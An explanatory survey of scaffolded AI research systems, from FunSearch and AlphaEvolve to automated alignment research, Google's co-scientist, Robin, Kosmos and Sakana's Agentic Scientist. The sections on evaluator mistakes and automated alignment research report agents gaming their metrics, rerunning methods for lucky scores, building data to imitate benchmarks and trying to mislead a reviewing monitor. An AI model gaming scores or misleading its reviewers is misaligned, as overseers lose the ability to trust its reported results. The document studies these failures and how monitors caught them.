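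Coordination gets harder as a team grows because the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. In the second Fermat run, the agents avoided most of these conversations by using a shared database and taking their assignments from one lead. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

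In formal mathematics, an agent can easily use other agents as tools. It can ask another agent to prove an exactly stated lemma, then use Lean to check the proof without discussion. An agent that asks another for a promising experiment has no such check on the answer.

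## Searching for new results with an automatic score

A program can sometimes score an idea even though nobody knows the best answer. For example, mathematicians don't know the best way to pack 26 circles of different sizes into a square, but a few lines of code can add up the radii in a proposed packing and check that no circles overlap. A scaffold can use such a score to steer a search. A model proposes a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the scaffold puts high-scoring programs back into the prompt for the next proposal. Unlike voting on steps, which favors the most common answer, this loop can keep a rare answer if it scores well.

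The best-known early system of this kind is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it on a problem about sets of points that mathematicians had studied for decades.

### One problem in the loop

A cap set is a collection of points with *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points are on a line. Lines can leave one side of the grid and re-enter on the other, so three different points are on a line exactly when their values add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, and at most 20 of its 81 cards can be on the table without forming a valid "set". In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set found before FunSearch contained 496 of them.

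The loop works as follows:

1. People write a short program that builds a cap set. It ranks all the points by a "priority" function, then goes down the ranking and adds every point that doesn't complete a line. The model may change only the priority function, which at first gives every point a priority of 0.
2. The evaluator runs the program and counts the points in the set. With equal priorities, the program takes the points in counting order and ends up with those that use only two of the three digits, so in eight dimensions it scores 2⁸, or 256.
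3. The scaffold picks two priority functions from its database, favoring those with high scores. It puts them in a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, and adds the heading of an empty version 2.
4. The model continues the text by writing version 2.
5. The evaluator runs the new version. If it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, the scaffold discards it. Otherwise the scaffold stores it with its score and returns to step 3.

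The model was Codey, a fast coding model from Google, with no extra training on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues generated about a million samples, typically running 15 copies of the program that calls the model and 150 evaluators in parallel. They don't think the model understood much about cap sets, and describe it as a source of varied, working programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

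A search like this can get stuck on one kind of program that small changes no longer improve. FunSearch therefore divides its database into "islands" that develop separately. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the top program from a surviving island.

FunSearch produced a priority function that builds a cap set of 512 points. Because the result is a short program and not just a list of points, people could read it and see how the set is constructed. Being able to read the program helped even more on the related problem of finding a lower limit on how fast cap sets can grow as dimensions are added. One program from FunSearch raised the limit from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that its code treated the coordinates symmetrically, so they restricted the next search to symmetrical solutions, and the limit rose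 to 2.2202. The best known upper limit was 2.756, so the true value remained very uncertain.

### Why feedback matters more than extra tries

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts when *p* is small.

| Chance of success per try | After 300 tries | After 3,000 tries | After 3 million tries |
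|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 95% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so *p* is rarely exactly zero. But *p* can easily be so small that no practical number of tries is likely to succeed, and then the scaffold has to raise it.

Feeding back partial successes can reduce the number of attempts a search needs, for the same reason that checking each step shortens a long task. Suppose a good program needs three changes, and the model has a one in 100 chance of making each one on any attempt. If each change raises the score by itself, the scaffold can keep it and put the improved program in the next prompt. The search then takes a few hundred attempts, instead of the million or so needed to get all three changes at once.

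Even with feedback, a whole search can have a low chance of success. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the eight-dimensional search 140 times, and only four runs found a set of 512 points. If that rate of about 3% is accurate, someone repeating the experiment would need roughly 100 runs for a 95% chance of finding such a set.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced a more general version, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator. Two Gemini models propose edits. The faster one makes most of the suggestions, and the stronger one occasionally makes better ones. Their prompts can contain earlier programs and their scores, research papers, and advice that a model has written for itself. To save computing, the evaluator can try each program on easy tests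 first and run more demanding ones only if the program does well.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerators |
| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from stronger models | None | Better results |
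| Scores to improve | One | Several at once |

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers). The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Strassen's method is valuable because it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed before AlphaEvolve's, but they can't be used this way.

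AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by making 15 successive edits to a standard program that searches for such methods. Some edits added random noise so that the search would explore more, and others pushed the numbers in the solution toward whole or half values. The evaluator rounded these numbers to exact values before checking the result, so a solution that was only approximately right could not pass.

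Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% and improved it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touched a central one, one more than the previous record.

AlphaEvolve's practical results were easier to value. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another rule made an important part of Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip design, though Google's other design tools independently detected the same waste.

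Novikov and colleagues tested what the parts contributed by taking them away one at a time. On matrix multiplication, the system did worse when it:

- kept starting from the original program instead of building on earlier ones
- left background information out of the prompt
- stopped writing advice for its own prompts
- could change only one function, instead of the whole file
- used only a small model.

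The first two tests had the same outcome on the sphere problem. Each result is an average over three runs. These ablations support the explanation that feedback raises *p*, at least on these two problems, but they also show that the model matters.

Mathematicians and computer scientists soon used AlphaEvolve more widely. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 problems. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) used structures that AlphaEvolve found to strengthen results about how hard some optimization problems are to solve even approximately. Other groups built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025, updated March 2026) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, using models that anyone can download. Under equal conditions, it also beat two other open systems on six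 of nine problems.

A newer group of systems gets its feedback from experiments. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes several explanations of, say, how fast a chemical reaction runs. The scaffold then picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most, so that the result rules some of them out. This needed between a half and a fifth as many experiments as the best competing methods, although it recovered the exact law in only 35% of the chemistry tasks. The experiments were also simulated. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that real biomedical tests are slow and expensive and often settle only part of a question. At a few tests a month, a search that needs 3,000 tries is impractical.

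### When the evaluator makes mistakes

An automatic score is only useful if it is accurate, and the rarer right answers are, the more accurate it has to be. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is right, and the evaluator accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. For that share to reach 90%, the evaluator could accept no more than about one wrong answer in 9,000.

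The loop makes this worse because accepted programs go back into the prompt. If a program scored well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, the model is likely to copy the exploit, and later versions may improve on it.

Lucky runs, which inflated the results in Epoch's test, cause a similar problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this in systems that design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. These systems typically score each design on about 100 questions. The winning designs lost more than 10% in accuracy on a new set of questions, compared with about 5% for a majority vote, which had not been selected for its score. The winners also scored lower when retested on the original questions with more repetitions. A remedy that takes little extra computation is to score every design roughly and then retest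 only the top fifth more carefully. With this two-stage scoring and a more robust way of comparing designs, even random search found a design that did about as well as a vote among ten answers.

An agent may also exploit the evaluator deliberately, and a person can easily overlook it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from Arcadia Impact, describes an agent that spent part of a fairly successful run gaming its metric. The researcher in charge missed this despite knowing the task well. The study of AI research discussed below counted such attempts across many more runs.

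### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this kind of search on AI safety research. Agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open language models out of ten kinds of bad behavior that benchmarks already measure.

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the result. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agent started each new round with an empty context window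 and a file listing what it had already tried.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The evaluator combined these scores with a geometric mean, multiplying them and taking a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, instead of the 57% an ordinary average would give, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

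| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
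| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

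These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because they come from the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. But for all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly every case, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. A score that combines several measurements is harder to raise by accident, and when agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to other tests.

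It is also harder to cheat, though some agents tried. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the record of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some attempts. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

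For comparison, 28 researchers with published work on these failures spent up to eight hours each on ideas of their own. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was unequal because the agents could test about 150 methods per failure and keep the best, while the researchers never saw a score for their ideas or had a chance to revise them. The result therefore shows the value of feedback at least as much as the quality of the agents' ideas.

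Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, in 30 runs of each kind. Giving five agents five different human directions didn't help either. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, seems to conflict with this, because its vague, varied assignments kept agents from all pursuing the same ideas. But the newer agents may have got part of their direction from the literature survey they already had and from a forum where they could read each other's results. Removing the survey in a test on sycophancy lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run.

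Most of the methods were familiar. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own better answers, following a published approach, and on power seeking, 95% used a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. These agents were good at making known methods work, which the agents in Epoch's test struggled to do.

Chen and colleagues also gave an early version of Opus 4.8 to agents running a weaker model, Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, the agents found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result is impressive for so little data, but it covers only the ten failures the agents were trying to reduce.

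Many safety problems have no such benchmark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to limit their conclusions to failures that people can already measure.

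### How much the framing does

All these searches depend on choices that people made before the loop started. Gideoni and colleagues provide the best evidence that those choices matter more than the details of the search. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods. One asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran into the next prompt, and repeats. It favors high-scoring programs only when it picks the final winner.

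Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems taken from AlphaEvolve, and the batch method did so on six, with a budget of $20 per problem. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine. Simple methods also compared well with more complex ones on programming contests and machine learning competitions.

Changing the problem had a much larger effect than changing the search. One of the nine problems is to find the smallest possible value of a certain quantity, and every method lowered the known limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to carry out. With the same budget, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. On the problem of packing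 26 circles, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with a lot of such advice, such as putting larger circles near the center, but in only one of three runs without it.

People who use AlphaEvolve report similar experiences. Novikov and colleagues say the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that the experts it studied spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

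This is a serious objection to giving the search algorithm most of the credit, but it weakens the broader claim about scaffolds less. Both simple methods are scaffolds too, since they call the model many times and use an evaluator to pick the best result. Without that structure, the model would make a single unchecked guess. The people who reframed the problem also didn't know what answer they would get, so the new framing counts as structure rather than as the discovery. But it did supply much of the direction, and people generally still do that work in current systems.

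On the 11-dimensional sphere problem, however, both simple methods reached only 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the search algorithm may not explain the gap. But in AlphaEvolve's ablations, building on earlier programs helped on this problem. The batch method also builds on earlier programs, but without preferring the best ones, so some of the benefit of feedback may come from showing the model any program that works.

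### Steps that do not look like progress

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have a more basic objection to searching by score. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. When the score was the robot's final distance from the exit, the search kept selecting robots that drove into dead ends near the exit, because the real route first led away from it. Only three of 40 runs solved the harder maze. Lehman and Stanley then ignored the distance and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere earlier robots hadn't. This "novelty search" solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs.

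Their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extends the argument to science and invention. The steps that lead to a discovery often don't resemble it, so a person who judges each step by how close it seems to the goal will reject some necessary ones. Early computers needed vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build a computer.

The objection applies to the example of three changes with one chance in 100 each. If the first change doesn't raise the score until the other two are in place, the scaffold has no basis for keeping it, and the search is back to one chance in a million. The best session in the data curation study got past a similar run of poor scores because its rules required the agent to keep trying different kinds of methods.

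Lehman and Stanley themselves helped write a 2022 paper that combined language models with evolution, using simulated robots. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite it as the first to show that a model and an automatic score can form a self-improving loop. Later systems also protect some variety. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve balances a program's score against properties such as its length and complexity, so an unusual program can survive without being the best overall. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing for several scores at once often improved the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that do well on different scores bring different ideas into the prompt.

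These measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. FunSearch's islands let a weak line of programs develop for a while, but the scaffold deletes it if it is still behind at the next four-hour deadline.

Chen and colleagues tried a more direct remedy in two extra runs, where an agent could use a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently new. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Benchmark scores stayed the same or improved, but in the longer conversations the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Across the main runs, agents that explored a wider range of methods didn't get higher scores. So seeking variety can lead to approaches that following a score would rule out, but it doesn't reliably improve results. Novelty search has so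 far worked best where a program can easily check for success, such as whether a robot has reached the exit.

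## Guiding research that has no automatic score

A program can count the points in a cap set, but it can't score an explanation of how a piece of DNA spreads from one species of bacteria to another. The real test is an experiment, which may take months, and a laboratory can run only a few at a time. Until then, a scaffold has to rely on quicker but weaker checks, such as arguments between agents, searches of earlier papers, a shared record of findings, and rubrics (lists of conditions that the work has to meet). Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue that such checks have become more urgent because models now produce hypotheses so quickly. They warn that without reliable checking on the same scale, the abundance of ideas could hold science back.

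### Debate and ranking

A model that proposes an idea has no particular reason to look for evidence against it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that tries to correct for this with two debates between agents. Before the experiments, an "Innovator" proposes risky hypotheses, a "Pragmatist" considers whether there is enough time and hardware to test them, and a "Contrarian" looks for weaknesses. A fourth agent turns the discussion into two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute. After the experiments, an "Optimist", a "Skeptic" and a "Methodologist" argue about what the results show before the system starts writing.

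A debate can expose a contradiction or a missing control experiment, but it adds no new facts about the world. Someone still has to choose which idea to test. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, describes several systems that make the choice through a contest. In one, agents attack each other's proposals and a neutral referee decides between them. Google's AI co-scientist runs a whole tournament:

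1. A scientist describes a research goal.
2. Some agents explore the literature and hold simulated debates, from which they write hypotheses.
3. Other agents review the hypotheses for flaws.
4. A ranking agent pairs the hypotheses and debates which of the two is better.
5. The system summarizes why hypotheses won or lost. Agents use the summary to improve the best ones, which then enter the tournament again.

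The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two hypotheses have ratings *A* and *B*, the chance that the one rated *A* wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. The rating predicts which hypothesis the judge will prefer, which may not be the true one. Models were weak judges of research proposals in TASTE. As with the votes on puzzle moves, repeating a match helps only if the judge doesn't keep making the same mistake.

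### A match with an unpublished result

A system like this is hard to test because a new hypothesis can take decades to confirm. Researchers at Imperial College London avoided the wait by asking the co-scientist a question they had already answered in the laboratory but hadn't published.

The question concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. They make their own protein shell, but to enter a new cell they need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A phage tail fits only certain bacteria, so it was unclear how cf-PICIs had spread to so many species. The laboratory's answer was that cf-PICIs take tails from many kinds of phage. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the researchers' paper on the test, reports that the co-scientist ranked the same hypothesis first. The researchers also examined the other four hypotheses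 in its top five, and some led to new lines of research in their laboratories.

In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team says the system reached in "a fraction of the time" what had taken them years. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, reports that it took about two days and quotes one of the researchers, Tiago Costa, comparing discovery to a 100-metre race in which scientists with an AI assistant might start at the 30-metre mark. Another researcher, José Penadés, was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer.

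The objection is that much of the answer was already in print. A commenter on Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quoted a *New Scientist* report that the team had published a 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA steal phage tails, and that the system had received it. At the time, the researchers thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later learned that cf-PICIs can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. *New Scientist* suggested that the co-scientist might have got the right answer by missing this supposed limit, which had held the researchers back. Penadés said everything had been published "but in different bits", and the system had put it together.

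Patel asked for this kind of combination of published findings in the magnesium example, so the result still has value despite the objection. But the objection changes what the co-scientist deserves credit for, because people had chosen a worthwhile question, supplied the most relevant paper, and spent years on the experiments that showed the answer was right. This is also a single case, so it can't show how often the ranking would put the right hypothesis first.

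The co-scientist has also proposed an idea its users had not considered. Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to dissolve condensates, droplets of molecules inside cells. Science and Technology Daily reports that the co-scientist suggested gluing them together instead, which might keep the cell from reading MYC, a gene involved in many cancers. The researchers found the idea attractive in concept, but that is only another expert opinion until someone tests it.

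### Robin and the laboratory

FutureHouse's Robin gets its feedback from the laboratory. It is the system behind the drug that Bricken gave as an example, and, like the co-scientist, it appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The search went as follows:

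1. Robin received the name of the disease, wrote questions about it, and had a literature agent called Crow answer them. After reviewing 151 papers, it listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease and a laboratory test for each.
2. A language model compared the ten in pairs. The winner was to help cells at the back of the eye swallow more debris, a job they do less well in people with the disease.
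3. Crow reviewed about 400 more papers, and Robin proposed 30 existing drugs. Another agent, Falcon, wrote a longer report on each, and a second tournament ranked them.
4. Scientists tested the top five candidates on cells in a dish.
5. A data agent called Finch analyzed the measurements. Finch can give different results on the same data, so Robin can run it ten times and look for a consensus.
6. Robin used the findings to suggest a follow-up experiment and another round of drugs, and the scientists tested ten of them.

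One of the first five, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more. In the second round, ripasudil, a related drug, did better still. Doctors in Japan already use it for glaucoma, which could shorten the route to a clinical trial. In the follow-up experiment, Y-27632 also roughly tripled the activity of a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. The pump may be another drug target.

People made decisions as well as carrying out instructions. They chose the disease, replaced the retinal material that Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads because beads were available, and told Finch what type of analysis to run. They also analyzed the data themselves and found that ripasudil increased swallowing 1.75-fold, far less than Finch's estimate of 7.5-fold. Both results favored the drug, so either would have sent the search in the same direction, but the difference would matter a great deal to a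 company deciding whether to pay for a trial. Ghareeb and colleagues note that this kind of measurement depends on judgements about which cells to count, and that human scientists also differ in those judgements.

It also guides only a few steps. FunSearch scored about a million programs, whereas Robin got results for 15 candidates. Most of the selection therefore happened in the literature searches and tournaments. Robin had some solid evidence to draw on there, because one of the papers it found had already shown that Y-27632 helps such cells from human donors swallow more. The new idea was to use this effect against the disease.

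Robin produces outlines of experiments that a scientist has to turn into exact instructions. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, told Science and Technology Daily that AI-written protocols often look complete but are unreliable, and compared them to a soufflé recipe in the hands of an inexperienced cook. A system called LabOS tries to help during the experiment. Its agents watch the bench through smart glasses and warn the scientist when something departs from the plan. This feedback comes sooner than the final measurement, but it can show only that the scientist is following the plan, and the plan may be wrong.

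### Kosmos and its shared record

Several of Robin's developers went on to build Kosmos, which works on data that people have already collected. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe its main advance as a "world model", a structured record that its agents share. A run has these steps:

1. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective.
2. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel. Each analyzes the data or searches the literature.
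3. It adds a summary of every result to the world model.
4. It uses the world model to choose the next tasks, and goes back to step 2.
5. When it judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites a paper or the code that produced it.

In a run of up to 12 hours, Kosmos writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers on average. The record helps the agents pursue one objective across about 200 tasks, but it doesn't establish whether a finding is true. Mitchener and colleagues therefore had scientists check 102 statements from three reports by repeating the analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the evidence Kosmos had cited. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the total.

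| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis, which interprets the two together | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The sample of synthesis statements is small, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 80%. The low figure is still a concern because the discovery would usually be in the synthesis. For example, explaining why an increase in a chemical protects cooled brains would contribute more to science than observing that the chemical increased.

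This is also the type of statement that software is least able to check. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a paper-writing system that leaves as much checking as possible to ordinary code. The code can recompute a number or confirm that a quotation appears in the cited paper's abstract, but an agent has to judge whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. Similarly, a citation in a Kosmos report shows the reader where to look, but the reader has to work out whether the conclusion follows.

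Seven academic groups estimated that a 20-cycle run of Kosmos did work that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues estimated 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. Their estimate measures how much work Kosmos did, but a good scientist might have known to skip most of those papers.

The scientists supplied a lot of direction. In one run, they gave Kosmos measurements from mouse brains and asked which metabolic changes might explain why cooling protected them from injury. Kosmos concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the original researchers had in a study that was then unpublished. Its results for the 15 main chemicals were almost identical to theirs. But the scientists had already directed it to look for metabolic changes, and the data came from an experiment the researchers had designed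 around their own question. Kosmos also tried to rule out that the brains were making these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the measurements showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it.

Of the seven findings that Mitchener and colleagues highlight, three reproduced earlier work and four added something new. Researchers sometimes had to correct Kosmos along the way. Science and Technology Daily describes a Stanford geneticist who gave it a dataset of 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two types of DNA region until she pointed this out, and then found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed. Kosmos deserves some credit for that result, but would probably have missed it without a person who understood what the column meant.

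### 950 agents and a strange repeat

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) describes a finding from the company's new molecular biology laboratory. Claude found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was also first noticed as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. No one yet knows what the new system does.

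Conventional software searches for such systems using features that people have listed beforehand, so it misses anything unusual in a way nobody expected. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues asked whether language models would notice what the software missed. They had agents survey the DNA around the genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 sequences in 21 hours. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

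One of the top candidates came from unusually large phages. The enzyme's gene was next to a series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, and a second gene that seemed to belong with them. Records of the agents' sessions show that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to signals they found inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The model itself was therefore able to spot the repeats, and the scaffold made sure that it looked in enough places.

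Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to Anthropic, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). They found that the repeats are highly active when such a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that the RNA copied from them appears as separate units. This is good evidence that the repeats do something in the cell, but it doesn't show what they do.

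### Who discovered it?

Some biologists objected to calling this a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what the cluster does. The enzyme was already known, and only the pattern around it was supposed to be new.

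Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputed even that, because his team had been studying the same structures since 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also notes that he had often used Claude in his work, and he wondered whether Anthropic's system had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies it. The session records are some evidence against his suspicion, since they show the agents working out the pattern from the DNA, but they can't rule out an influence from training data.

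If Anthropic is right, Claude could have found the pattern independently even if Mestre's team found it first. The same thing happened in the Imperial test, where a match with an unpublished result counted as the system's success. But Imperial's researchers set that test themselves and knew they had the result first, whereas Mestre learned of the match from a company's announcement.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be a discoverer. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman describe a "cognitivist" view that only those with certain mental capacities, such as an awareness of their own reasoning, can be discoverers. They reject this view and argue that a discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in what is known. By that standard Claude might count as a discoverer, but only for a small gap, because the agents showed that a pattern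 exists while the larger question of its function is still open.

The trellis claim depends more on what the scaffold and the people contributed than on who gets credit for the discovery. People chose a family of enzymes in which oddities had proved useful before, and they ran the experiments. The agents read far more DNA than people could have inspected by eye and decided which few systems were worth testing in the laboratory.

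### Rubrics and The Agentic Scientist

In October 2026, Sakana AI released a scaffold that puts a check after every stage of a project. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tool that can assist a researcher or work alone.

| Stage | What the agents do | What the work has to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Turn a person's brief into a starting program, a scoring program and rules, unless people supply these | An agent reviews the design, and software runs short tests |
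| Idea | Write a hypothesis that results could refute, a plan and a rubric, without running anything | Software rejects a plan with missing parts |
| Experiment | Write and test versions of the program on a fixed budget | The scoring program and the rubric |
| Evidence | Remove or swap parts of the best program, and study how it behaves | A separate agent rejects ablations that change more than one thing |
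| Paper | Write a manuscript with a map from each claim to its source | Software checks the map, and an independent agent looks for overstated conclusions |

Different agents handle the idea and the experiment, so the one running the experiment can't quietly change the hypothesis to suit the results. Several workers can explore different ideas in parallel, and each shares its conclusions at the end of a cycle. One gap in the design is that a correct program with a higher score becomes a worker's new best even if it hasn't passed the rubric. Passing the whole rubric only marks an idea as complete.

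Lange and colleagues used an early version to research error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard method, which passes errors backward through the layers. People chose the topic, the starting point and the benchmarks, and wrote the first rubrics. One rubric barred the system from secretly using backpropagation, which would have raised the score but defeated the purpose of the research. The system extended error diffusion from two categories to many and made its training more stable. People then moved the method to simulated control tasks and set up the new environments.

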